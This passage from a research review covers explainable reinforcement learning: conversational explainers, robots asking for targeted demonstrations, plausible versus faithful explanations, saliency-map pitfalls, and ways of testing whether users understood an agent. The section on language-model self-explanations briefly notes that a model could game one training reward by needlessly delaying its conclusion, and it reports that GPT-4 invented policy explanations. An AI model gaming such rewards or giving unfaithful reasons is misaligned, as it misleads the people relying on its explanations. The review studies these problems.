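Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with a robot arm and a version of Sudoku that uses colours instead of numbers. When a participant picked a colour that would lead to failure, the robot interrupted before they could place it. One group heard only that the move would fail, and another also heard why. The researchers predicted, among other things, that people would find the robot more helpful and more intelligent if it gave reasons, and they present the study as evidence that the method works. Comparing these two groups is a fair test of adding a reason. The third condition is less informative because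 its participants hadn't made a mistake that the robot detected. They may have rated the robot differently because they played better or because it never interrupted them.

RARE corrects one reward at a time. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) presents a successor, SPEAR, designed to do the coaching in a single explanation.

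### Language models that pass questions to explanation tools

All these methods need questions in a form that a program can process. A language model can translate between everyday language and that form, while a separate program computes the answer. Two systems from 2025 do this for RL policies. TalkToAgent uses several language models to match a user's question to a suitable explanation method, such as one that describes an action's expected outcome or one that produces a counterfactual. In AXIS, a language model queries a simulator, for example about what would have happened without one of the agents, and writes an explanation from the results.

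The largest comparison with people comes from research on planning. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to plan an afternoon for a family that didn't have time for everything. In a small version of the task, the parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match. If someone asks how to find time to cook, a planning program works out which goals the family would have to drop, and a language model turns the result into "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

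The real task had 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that cannot all be met together, but can be if any one of them is dropped. Participants had 15 minutes to find a combination of goals worth as many points as possible, out of a maximum of 27. One group of 65 people chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates. The other group, of 66, could type any question or pick one that a language model suggested.

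| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum of 27 | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant, but people with the language model gave significantly higher ratings on the two questions about how helpful the explanations were. They asked half as many questions, though not necessarily because they needed less information. The language model could turn one question into several requests to the planner, and it made about 42 requests per person.

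In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the benefits of conversational explanations build up with use. Alternatively, people who worked harder at the task may have both asked more questions and scored higher. The experiment compared typing questions with choosing them from a menu. Because both groups could ask as many questions as they liked, it did not test whether a conversation is better than a single explanation.

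In the study's pilot, people often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggestions. In the main study, 62% of the questions people asked were suggested ones, and half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of its mistakes were failures to pass a question to the planner. The researchers did not check whether its summaries of the planner's answers were accurate.

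A language model could also adapt its vocabulary and level of detail to each user, which Fouilhé and colleagues describe as an advantage of the approach. Their experiment did not test this adaptation separately, so the higher ratings may be due only to fluent wording.

### When the robot needs the listener's help

Sometimes the robot is the one who lacks information. Researchers often teach robots by demonstration, in which a person guides the arm through a task and the robot infers a reward function from the movements. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

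Their model of the demonstrations shows why the robot can't tell which is true:

P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how carefully she controlled it while demonstrating. If β is zero, the movements look the same whatever θ is.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, judged against how much they vary in simulations where someone attends to them and in simulations where no one does. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take that feature into account. When it learns from them, it gives most weight to the feature it asked about.

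Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They knew the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. Each gave new demonstrations under three conditions: after a plain request, after watching the robot perform the task with what it had learned so far, and after hearing which feature was unclear. The researchers chose that feature in advance, so the explanation was always correct.

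The learned reward function improved after explanations and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. On a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best movements, the changes were +0.021 with an explanation, −0.018 with a plain request and −0.016 after watching the robot. The differences were significant (p < 0.001), but they depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. It gave extra weight to the unclear feature only in the explanation condition. When the researchers applied the same weighting to every condition, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the change after explanations was −0.017.

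So the explanation seems to have helped mainly by indicating to the robot what the person was attending to. Merker and colleagues justify the weighting on these grounds, because after a plain request the person might have been concentrating on anything. People did follow the explanation. Most said they had emphasised the named feature, and their movements varied more on the other features. When they only watched the robot, they often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But explanations did not reduce their workload and were no more popular than watching the robot, with five votes each.

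A second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced demonstrations with choices. The robot shows the person two simulated movements and asks which she prefers. It keeps what it learned about the features she demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the unclear ones, and chooses pairs of movements that differ in the unclear features. It can also name the unclear feature and ask her to focus on it.

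Another 12 people answered ten such questions for each of two tasks in four versions, with the improved starting point, the explanation, both or neither. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward function, and each helped more when combined with the other. With explanations, people found the questions easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported less workload, but they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. Their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly.

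The researchers again told the robot which features were unclear, so the study measured the value of a correct explanation, not how often the robot would produce one. In simulations where only one feature was unclear, asking about that feature alone improved the results over the first few questions but then made them worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

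### Which findings have reached RL agents

In 2020, the parts of a conversational explainer for RL agents existed separately. Madumal (2020), in *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists the dialogue protocol and the action influence models as finished work, but fitting explanations to the listener's knowledge was still in progress. The models are based on a definition of explanation that depends on what the listener already knows, but their explanations don't change with the listener's knowledge or objections, so Maya and Tom would get the same answer.

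RARE responds to differences between people, but it tells them about the rewards in the task rather than how a trained agent chooses its actions. If the agent has learned something other than what its designer rewarded, a person who has learned the rewards perfectly from RARE could still predict its actions wrongly. The robots in the two teaching studies describe a gap in what they have learned, which is closer to explaining the agent itself. But they don't infer what the person has in mind. They ask her to attend to one feature and then assume that she does.

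Follow-up questions are the easiest move in the dialogue protocol to support, because a language model can keep track of the conversation. Arguments are harder, because a viewer who objects that the agent should have taken the coin may have either misunderstood the grid or found a fault in the policy. To respond properly, the program would have to find out which, and concede if she is right.

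## Explanations that sound right but do not describe the agent

A program that answers every follow-up question fluently may still be wrong about the agent. An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing, and faithful if it describes what produced the behaviour. Research on how people explain things is mostly about plausibility, because it studies which explanations people give and accept. Even people's explanations of their own behaviour can be plausible without being faithful.

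### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and say why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

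Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. In another of their experiments, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect, so reading it gave the others no advantage in judging its effect. Such reports can still be right if the real cause is noticeable and of a kind people would expect.

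The evidence on whether people can explain their own choices is mixed. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and compared their accounts of how they chose with the process that best fitted their choices. Accuracy varied widely, but participants were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study concerned what caused the decision process, and so does not show that people are wrong about the process itself. Both sets of findings could be correct, because someone may know that she weighed rent against distance without knowing that she favoured a flat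 because she saw it last. But a human explanation that sounds right is still weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, and so is an explanation from a program that learned from such explanations.

### Rationales for a frog

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a program could explain an agent's move as a person would have explained it. The paper accepts that people often make up plausible reasons on the spot, but points out that listeners still get some insight from these reasons.

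The researchers tried this with Frogger. Twelve players thought aloud as they played, explaining 225 moves. The researchers used these explanations to write rules for generating many similar sentences, and they trained a neural network to turn a situation, a move and its result into a sentence. On three maps, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences matched the rule for the situation, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common type of sentence. This shows that the sentences fitted what was happening on the screen, but not that they fitted the agent's reasons, because the rules came from human players' explanations.

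Fifty-three people watched three robots make the same moves and ranked them by how satisfied they were with what each one said. They preferred the robot that gave rationales, followed by the one that only announced its moves, and then the one that displayed numbers. One participant said the rationales let them "get into" the robot's mind.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained the network directly on what players said. Sixty people explained more than 2,000 moves, with the game pausing after each one. One version of the network received only the 7 by 7 squares around the frog, and the other received the whole board. In a first study, 128 people rated rationales from one version or the other. They rated both versions above randomly chosen human explanations for confidence in the frog, human-likeness, justification and understandability, though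 below the best human ones. In a second study, 65 people compared the two versions:

| Question | Preferred the 7 by 7 version | Preferred the whole-board version |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Ehsan and colleagues argue that rationales are practical because non-experts understand them immediately, the program can produce them in real time, and people accept such explanations from each other. They acknowledge that rationales need not reveal how the agent decides, and they recommend adding other kinds of explanation when accuracy matters.

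The network receives the board and the move but no information about how the agent chose the move. If an agent that moves at random happens to hop left, the network will produce the same sentence as it would for an expert agent that made the same move on the same board. The 2019 studies could not detect this problem because human players had made all the moves that participants saw, so there was no agent whose choices the rationales could explain correctly or incorrectly.

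People's preference for the whole-board version adds to the problem. The researchers had found that a Q-learning agent could play well with only a limited view of the board. A log outside that view cannot be such an agent's reason for moving, however sensible the explanation sounds. Participants also took the longer rationales as a sign of planning, and one said that knowing the agent's plans would help to catch mistakes before they happened. A table of Q-values contains no plan, so this participant would be relying on a plan that does not exist.

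The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. When someone guesses at her own reasons, she draws on how people generally behave, which is relevant to her because she is a person. Ehsan and colleagues themselves note that RL agents do not learn to play Frogger the way people do.

### Right predictions, wrong reasons

A surrogate should be more faithful than a rationale because it is trained on the agent's own choices. Half of the works on surrogates in Saulières's survey use decision trees. But a tree can correctly predict all of the agent's moves and still give the wrong reasons for them.

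Two small decision trees match the agent in the five-square grid world in every state on its usual route. The first sends the agent right if it holds the key and left if it doesn't. The second sends it left if the key is lying somewhere to its left, and right otherwise. After someone has moved the key to square 3, the agent still goes left. The first tree predicts this and the second doesn't, so only the first describes what the agent responds to. The surrogate tree behind distal explanations needs the same kind of check, because its accuracy on ordinary games can't rule out this error.

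Changing one thing and watching the result is called an intervention, and it can test explanations in words too. Suppose a viewer hears three explanations of why the agent first went left from square 2. To test each one, we change the fact it mentions and see whether the move changes. We can do this with the trained agent, or train a new agent after making the change:

| Explanation | Change | Trained agent goes | Newly trained agent goes |
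|---|---|---|---|
| It did not have the key | Give it the key | Right | Right |
| The key was on the left | Move the key to square 3 | Left | Right |
| The door was locked | Unlock the door | Left | Right |

Only the first explanation passes the test on the trained agent. The agent's state doesn't include the key's position or the lock, so changing either can't affect its first move. The other two explanations are true of its training. If the door were unlocked from the start, the exit would be two moves away and worth 9, and a new agent would learn to go right. So "because the door was locked" explains how the agent came to behave this way, but it would mislead someone who is about to unlock the door.

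A false explanation can pass a test that does not include an intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues this about a method that describes a language model's internal state in words and then checks whether the state can be reconstructed from the description. The description only has to identify the state to pass, so it can still be wrong about what the state does.

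According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly test an explanation of an RL agent by removing the features or states it identifies as critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs. A large drop supports the explanation. They may also remove everything else and expect little change. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) make this kind of test part of the explanation. Their program searches for the smallest change to the state that makes the agent act differently, and maps the connected states in which its action stays the same. The program uses the agent itself rather than a surrogate model, but the search requires a state made up of separate, discrete variables, which a screen image does not provide.

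### Stories about saliency maps

The highlights on a saliency map make it easy to tell a story about what the agent is doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence about RL agents. Forty of the claims went beyond what the agent focused on and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

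Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories. They used versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score and let the game redraw the screen. Most saliency methods instead blur or mask pixels, which can produce images that would never occur in the game. An agent may react to such an image because it is strange rather than because something important is missing.

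In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents are known to make a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. A saliency map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, its strength depended on the tunnel's position, and mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the highlight.

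In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent then played worse, to varying degrees, but the score stayed about as salient. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how it mattered.

The third explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, because closer enemies seemed more salient. In 1,000 frames of play, the relationship between distance and salience was weak, and it was positive for some enemies and negative for others. Moving the enemies closer or further away had no detectable effect on their salience.

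These three case studies used one type of agent and mostly measured the saliency maps rather than the agent's aims, so the Breakout agent might still aim at some tunnels. But the experiments undermine inferring an agent's reason from a bright patch on a map. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with interventions.

### What language models add

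The language-model interfaces for planning programs put another program's answer into words. When a language model works out the explanation itself, it can make up more of it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to limit this by training a surrogate, a decision tree that imitates the agent. A language model then explains each action using the rules in the tree that led to it.

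They tested the method on simulated search-and-rescue teams whose policies they had written by hand, so they knew the true reason for each move. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The hardest cases were moves that fitted both strategies. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy in these cases, with 20 explanations behind each figure:

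| What GPT-4 received about the agent | Clears rubble first | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of its moves | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing about its policy | 70% | 0% |

Without the rules, GPT-4 assumed that a rescue agent would behave like a sensible rescuer. Similarly, the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments reported the causes they would have expected. Even with the rules, GPT-4 correctly named the exploring agents' specific goal in only 35% of cases.

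Explanations based on the rules contained far less invented content than the others. GPT-4 sometimes invented more when it was given examples of the agent's moves than when it was given no information, apparently because having no information made it more cautious. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may invent less.

Zhang and colleagues also had 29 people predict the agents' next moves. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with the rule-based explanations as with none, and 14 times as high as with the explanations based on example moves. These ratios suggest that the explanations based on example moves made predictions worse, although the researchers don't report testing this. Participants still liked these explanations about as much as the rule-based ones. In interviews, some said they knew the explanations didn't match the agent's strategy but liked them at least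 as much anyway, because they could be true of a different policy.

Participants also had to mark anything false or illogical, and what they marked had no significant relationship to what GPT-4 had invented. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably spot such inventions. The estimate is too imprecise to confirm this, since it is compatible with anything from no ability to considerable ability, but it doesn't support relying on users to catch errors.

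*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself to explain policies, with rewards based on a model of how people judge explanations. The paper reports that readers predicted the agents' true decisions more accurately with these explanations than with explanations produced by other training methods. The explanations must therefore contain correct information about what the agents do, but, as with the two trees, this does not establish why they do it.

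Some agents are themselves language models that write out reasons before acting, and RL may shape both the reasons and the actions. The two may not match, since a reward for correct decisions alone gives no credit for stating the reasons behind them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) measures the match by changing one factor in a prompt and recording whether the decision flips and whether the model mentions that factor. It then rewards agreement between the two. *Why2Speak* (2026) cuts the written reasoning short or replaces it with filler to test whether the decision depends on it. One of its training schemes gives 1 point for a correct decision and 1.3 if completing the reasoning changed the decision. A model might earn that bonus just by delaying a conclusion it could have reached at once, so dependence on the reasoning does not prove that the reasoning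 is accurate. *Why2Speak* also compares the stated reasons with those that can be decoded from the model's internal activity. For robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) notes that proving the written reasoning causes the action requires interventions, which are generally impractical as a training target. It instead trains on a weaker condition that can be checked from the text and actions alone. Without such training or tests, there is less reason to believe that an agent's stated reasons are faithful.

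### When a simplified explanation is true enough

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation produced after training may not describe how the agent decides. They argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People get by with rough ideas of what other people, pets and robots are thinking, which is also the usual defence of the intentional stance.

This is a good defence of leaving things out. "It did not have the key" omits the door, the exit and the discount factor, but it still passes the test on the trained agent. Kekić and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for a certain class of systems, exactly one simplified model gives the same results under intervention as the full system. An explanation can therefore be much simpler than the agent without being false. The defence does not cover a rationale that depends only on the move and would be the same for any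 agent that made it.

It is also hard to know when an explanation is faithful enough. "It is going to clear the rubble" fits an exploring agent's current move but will be wrong about the next one. A user may act on a single explanation, without the years a dog owner has to correct her ideas about her dog. Zhang and colleagues' participants were poor judges of which explanations to trust, so the designer has to check them. This involves testing changes the user is likely to meet, such as a moved key or an unlocked door, and telling her which ones the explanation does not cover.

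## Testing whether people understood

A designer can experiment on an agent to check whether an explanation of it is true, but she has to test the explanation on people to find out whether it helps them understand the agent. The easiest test is to ask them how good the explanation was, and many studies of RL agents do this. How reliably their answers show whether they understood the agent depends on what they look for in an explanation and how well they can judge their own understanding.

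### What makes an explanation seem good

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that people judge an explanation largely by its coherence, or how well it fits with what they already believe. Other things being equal, they also prefer explanations that are simple (citing few causes) and general (accounting for many events). In Read and Marcus-Newhall's experiment, pregnancy was both a simple and a general explanation of Cheryl's symptoms, because one cause accounted for all three.

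Preferring simple explanations is often reasonable, but people can take it too far. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) concluded that people use simplicity to estimate an explanation's probability when they have no clear information about that probability. In her experiments, the complex explanation had to be about four times as probable as the simple one before people chose it.

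The preference for simple explanations also depends on the causal structure. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause could replace two in explaining two separate effects. It was weaker when there was only one effect to explain, and it reversed for another causal structure. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* found that people's probability estimates depended mostly on how much an explanation accounted for, and that simplicity had little or no effect. Simplicity may have mattered so little because the researchers stated the joint probability outright, which had also weakened the preference in Lombrozo's last experiment.

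An explanation can have all these qualities and still be wrong about an agent. "The key was on the left" failed when the key was moved, but it is simple, fits what people know about keys and doors, and accounts for every game in the usual grid. A viewer who has seen only that grid has no reason to rate it below the correct explanation, that the agent did not have the key. If she already believes the agent looks for the key, she may prefer the wrong explanation because it fits her belief.

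### Why people overrate their understanding

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes most people's understanding of how things work as coarse and full of gaps.

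People may overrate their understanding because they mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts make it work, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, because they assume that understanding it at one level means understanding it at a deeper one. Someone who understands the sentence "the agent is about to move left" could similarly think she understands why the agent is about to do so.

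Studies of explainable AI have found the same kind of overconfidence. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites experiments in which people who engaged with explanations became too confident in their decisions, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Trust can also fall while understanding improves. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Complete but partly incorrect explanations improved people's mental models more than correct but incomplete ones, but also reduced their trust.

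A high satisfaction rating could mean that an explanation was informative, that it agreed with what the person already thought, or that they had not yet discovered what they didn't understand.

### Comparing the measures

Researchers who measure satisfaction and trust often follow recommendations by Robert Hoffman and colleagues. Gyevnar and Towers warn that these researchers often lack a grounding in survey design, which can introduce errors and bias. Answers may also change with the wording of the questions and who takes part. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do. A misleading explanation also affects what people do, so the test needs a right answer or a score.

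| Measure | What a good result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust ratings | People like the explanation and may be willing to use it | That their idea of the agent is correct |
| Predicting the next action | People can work out what the agent will do in the situations tested | That they know its goal or its reasons |
| Identifying the goal | People know what the agent is working towards | That they can predict a particular move |
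| Choosing the better agent | People can pick an agent for a purpose | That they understand either agent |
| Performance in a joint task | The explanation is useful | That it is useful because people understand the agent |

Researchers can easily score people's predictions of an agent's next action, but the agent may take hundreds of actions to reach its goal, and people can infer little about the rest from knowing one of them. Asking people about the agent's sub-goal, such as fetching a key, covers a more useful stretch of time. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label the sub-goals by hand, and a model-free agent may not have any.

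An explanation can also give away the answer to the test. If it mentions the agent's next action, asking for the next action only checks that people read it. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking which change to the state would make the agent act differently, but a counterfactual explanation usually contains that answer. A viewer who has read "with the key, it would have gone right" can just repeat that giving the agent the key would make it go right. Asking her where the agent would go if someone moved the key is a better test.

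People can choose the better of two agents by noticing one bad mistake, such as Ms Pac-Man running into a ghost, without learning much about either policy. An explanation can therefore improve people's results on one test of understanding but not on another. Gajcin and Dusparic's counterfactuals helped people predict what agents would do, but did not make them significantly better at choosing the right agent. Anderson and colleagues' participants described their agent better when they had both reward bars and saliency maps, but did not reliably predict its actions better.

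Performance in a joint task is the closest of these measures to practical use. In one study that Gyevnar and Towers cite, people solved chess puzzles with explanations from a program. But people can also do well in a joint task without any explanation. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), people played a simple game about containing wildfires, and an AI system limited which actions they could choose. The results suggest that a person and an AI system together can do better than either would alone. Players can score higher this way without understanding why the system removed some of the actions.

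For this reason, Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation. They add that a plain description of the agent's next action can sometimes serve as the baseline, to test whether an explanation adds anything. They would also keep the ratings, because these may help predict whether people will adopt a method. Comparing ratings with performance can also reveal overconfidence. Someone with a firm but false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who got no explanation.

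### Identifying what a Ms Pac-Man agent was trying to do

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to identify the goals of trained agents. They note that of 74 papers in an earlier survey of explainable RL, only 16 included a study of users, and that most such studies have tested whether people can predict the next action. They trained four agents to play Ms Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

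- 1 point for each dot eaten
- 1 point for each energy pill, and for each ghost eaten while a pill made this possible
- half a point for each time step survived
- minus half a point for each time step alive, which encouraged the agent to lose a life quickly

In each question, participants saw a situation from the game with an explanation, and they chose one of the four goals. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation:

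- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training
- a sentence and a chart about the rewards the agent expected in each of the next 40 time steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map for the agent's next action

They also rated their confidence in every answer. After the four questions on each type, they rated how well that type had helped them understand the agent's goal. The table combines these results, and its last row gives the results expected from guessing.

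| Explanation | Correct | People with at least 3 of 4 correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers | Understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 44 | 271 of 400 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 180 of 400 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 220 of 400 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 188 of 400 | 24% | 3.23 |
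| Guessing | 25% | 5 | | | |

Towers and colleagues count only the videos as better than chance because accuracy with them was well above 25% for all four goals. They don't report a significance test against 25%, but 400 random guesses would usually be roughly 21% to 29% correct, so the 34.9% for expected rewards is unlikely to be luck. Most of that advantage over chance came from one goal, though. People were right about 30% of the time on average for three of the agents, and 50.5% of the time for the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign without understanding anything else in the chart.

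A single goal also raised the average for next-action descriptions. People identified the agent whose goal was survival 46.5% of the time but averaged about 23% for the others. With these descriptions, they chose survival 144 times and eating dots 111 times, although each was the right answer only 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent had a goal a human player might have, but say this needs more research. The other answers fit this idea less well, since people chose losing a life 86 times and eating pills and ghosts only 59 times, even though a human player is much more likely to want the pills and ghosts.

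With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, people most often thought it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map conveys a goal only if the parts of the screen that people think matter for it match those that matter to the neural network. People also had trouble with the videos when two goals led to similar behaviour. When the goal was to eat dots, slightly more people chose pills and ghosts than chose dots.

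Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For next-action descriptions, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were correct, fewer than guessing would give. People rated these descriptions almost as helpful as the videos for understanding the agent's goal, but they identified the goal correctly far less often with the descriptions. The reward charts had the lowest rating for understanding but the second-highest accuracy. The next-action descriptions were the easiest sentences to read, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the goal. Answering four questions before giving the ratings did not bring people's ratings into line with their accuracy.

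The result for the videos is encouraging, but the task suited them because a video shows several moves in a row, while saliency maps and next-action descriptions concern a single move. No group watched ordinary clips of the agent, so the experiment can't show that clips of similar situations from training work better than any other footage. Towers also helped develop three of the four methods, including the videos. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that there were only four questions per method and no attention checks during the survey.

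### What these experiments can support

Experiments like this one are most informative when they compare explanations of the same agent in the same situations. The videos probably conveyed the Ms Pac-Man agents' goals better than the saliency maps did, but the 53% figure is a poor guide to how often people would identify the goal of a household robot. Comparing scores between studies is also risky, because there is no standard benchmark and some tasks are easier to guess than others. When a task has only a few possible actions, people can often find the answer by elimination.

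The participants are often crowd workers, who take part in online studies for small payments. They are usually not experts in machine learning, which makes them suitable for this research, but a wrong answer has little consequence for them. Many researchers exclude people who fail comprehension questions, as Narayanan and colleagues did with a large share of their recruits. This removes careless participants, but also people who found the format too hard and might get nothing from the explanation.

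Participants also see the agent only briefly. The median participant in the Ms Pac-Man study finished the survey in 14 minutes, including the instructions for four types of explanation. Someone who lives with a robot for months will see far more of its behaviour. She may learn how it usually behaves without needing explanations, or discover that an explanation she liked at first was wrong.

An objective test can still have an unreliable answer key. Towers and colleagues defined each agent's goal as the reward they trained it on, but observed that the agents sometimes pursued these goals poorly. If an agent has learned something slightly different from what its designer rewarded, a participant who correctly describes its behaviour could get no credit. Tests that ask participants to predict the agent's actual moves avoid this problem.

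### Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

A persuasive explanation can lead someone to follow a program's bad advice. Miller proposes that, instead of recommending an option and explaining it, programs should often give people evidence for and against the options they are considering, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He describes two imaginary friends, Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and points out its strengths and weaknesses. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. As with satisfaction ratings, this preference does not show that people would make better decisions with Prudence.

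Research on expert decision-making offers better support. Gary Klein and colleagues found that people use intuition to narrow a decision down to a few options, then look for evidence about each one. In a study Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

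His example is a program that helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion. It highlights three likely conditions out of seven without indicating which is most likely. If the doctor picks one, the program shows her that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, but its asymmetrical shape counts against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

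In the proposal, Miller also revises his view of contrastive explanation, which he had put first among the findings of his 2017 survey. He now objects that such explanations usually give only reasons for the program's choice and against the alternatives. In the grid-world game, a player thinking of taking the coin would hear only that the exit is worth more. Prudence would add that the coin is just one move away. Miller would keep contrasts but let people compare any two options.

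A balanced list of arguments helps someone who has to make a decision herself. If a viewer instead asks why an agent went left, the list could include considerations that didn't affect the agent's choice. The idea therefore suits RL agents better when they advise a person. Reward decomposition could then supply some of the evidence, because it lists an action's advantages and disadvantages according to the agent's own values.

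Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than following advice. He therefore recommends the approach for fairly important, infrequent decisions that leave time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

### Tests of the proposal

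Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 people judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their program calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price range:

weight of evidence = log (P(feature | this price range) / P(feature | the other price ranges))

In an invented example, 60% of expensive houses are new but only 20% of other houses are. Being new then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight would count against that price range.

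One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three price ranges. Participants gave a probability for each range, and the researchers graded these probabilities using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the correct answers.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence about the hidden prediction | Evidence about every option |
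|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

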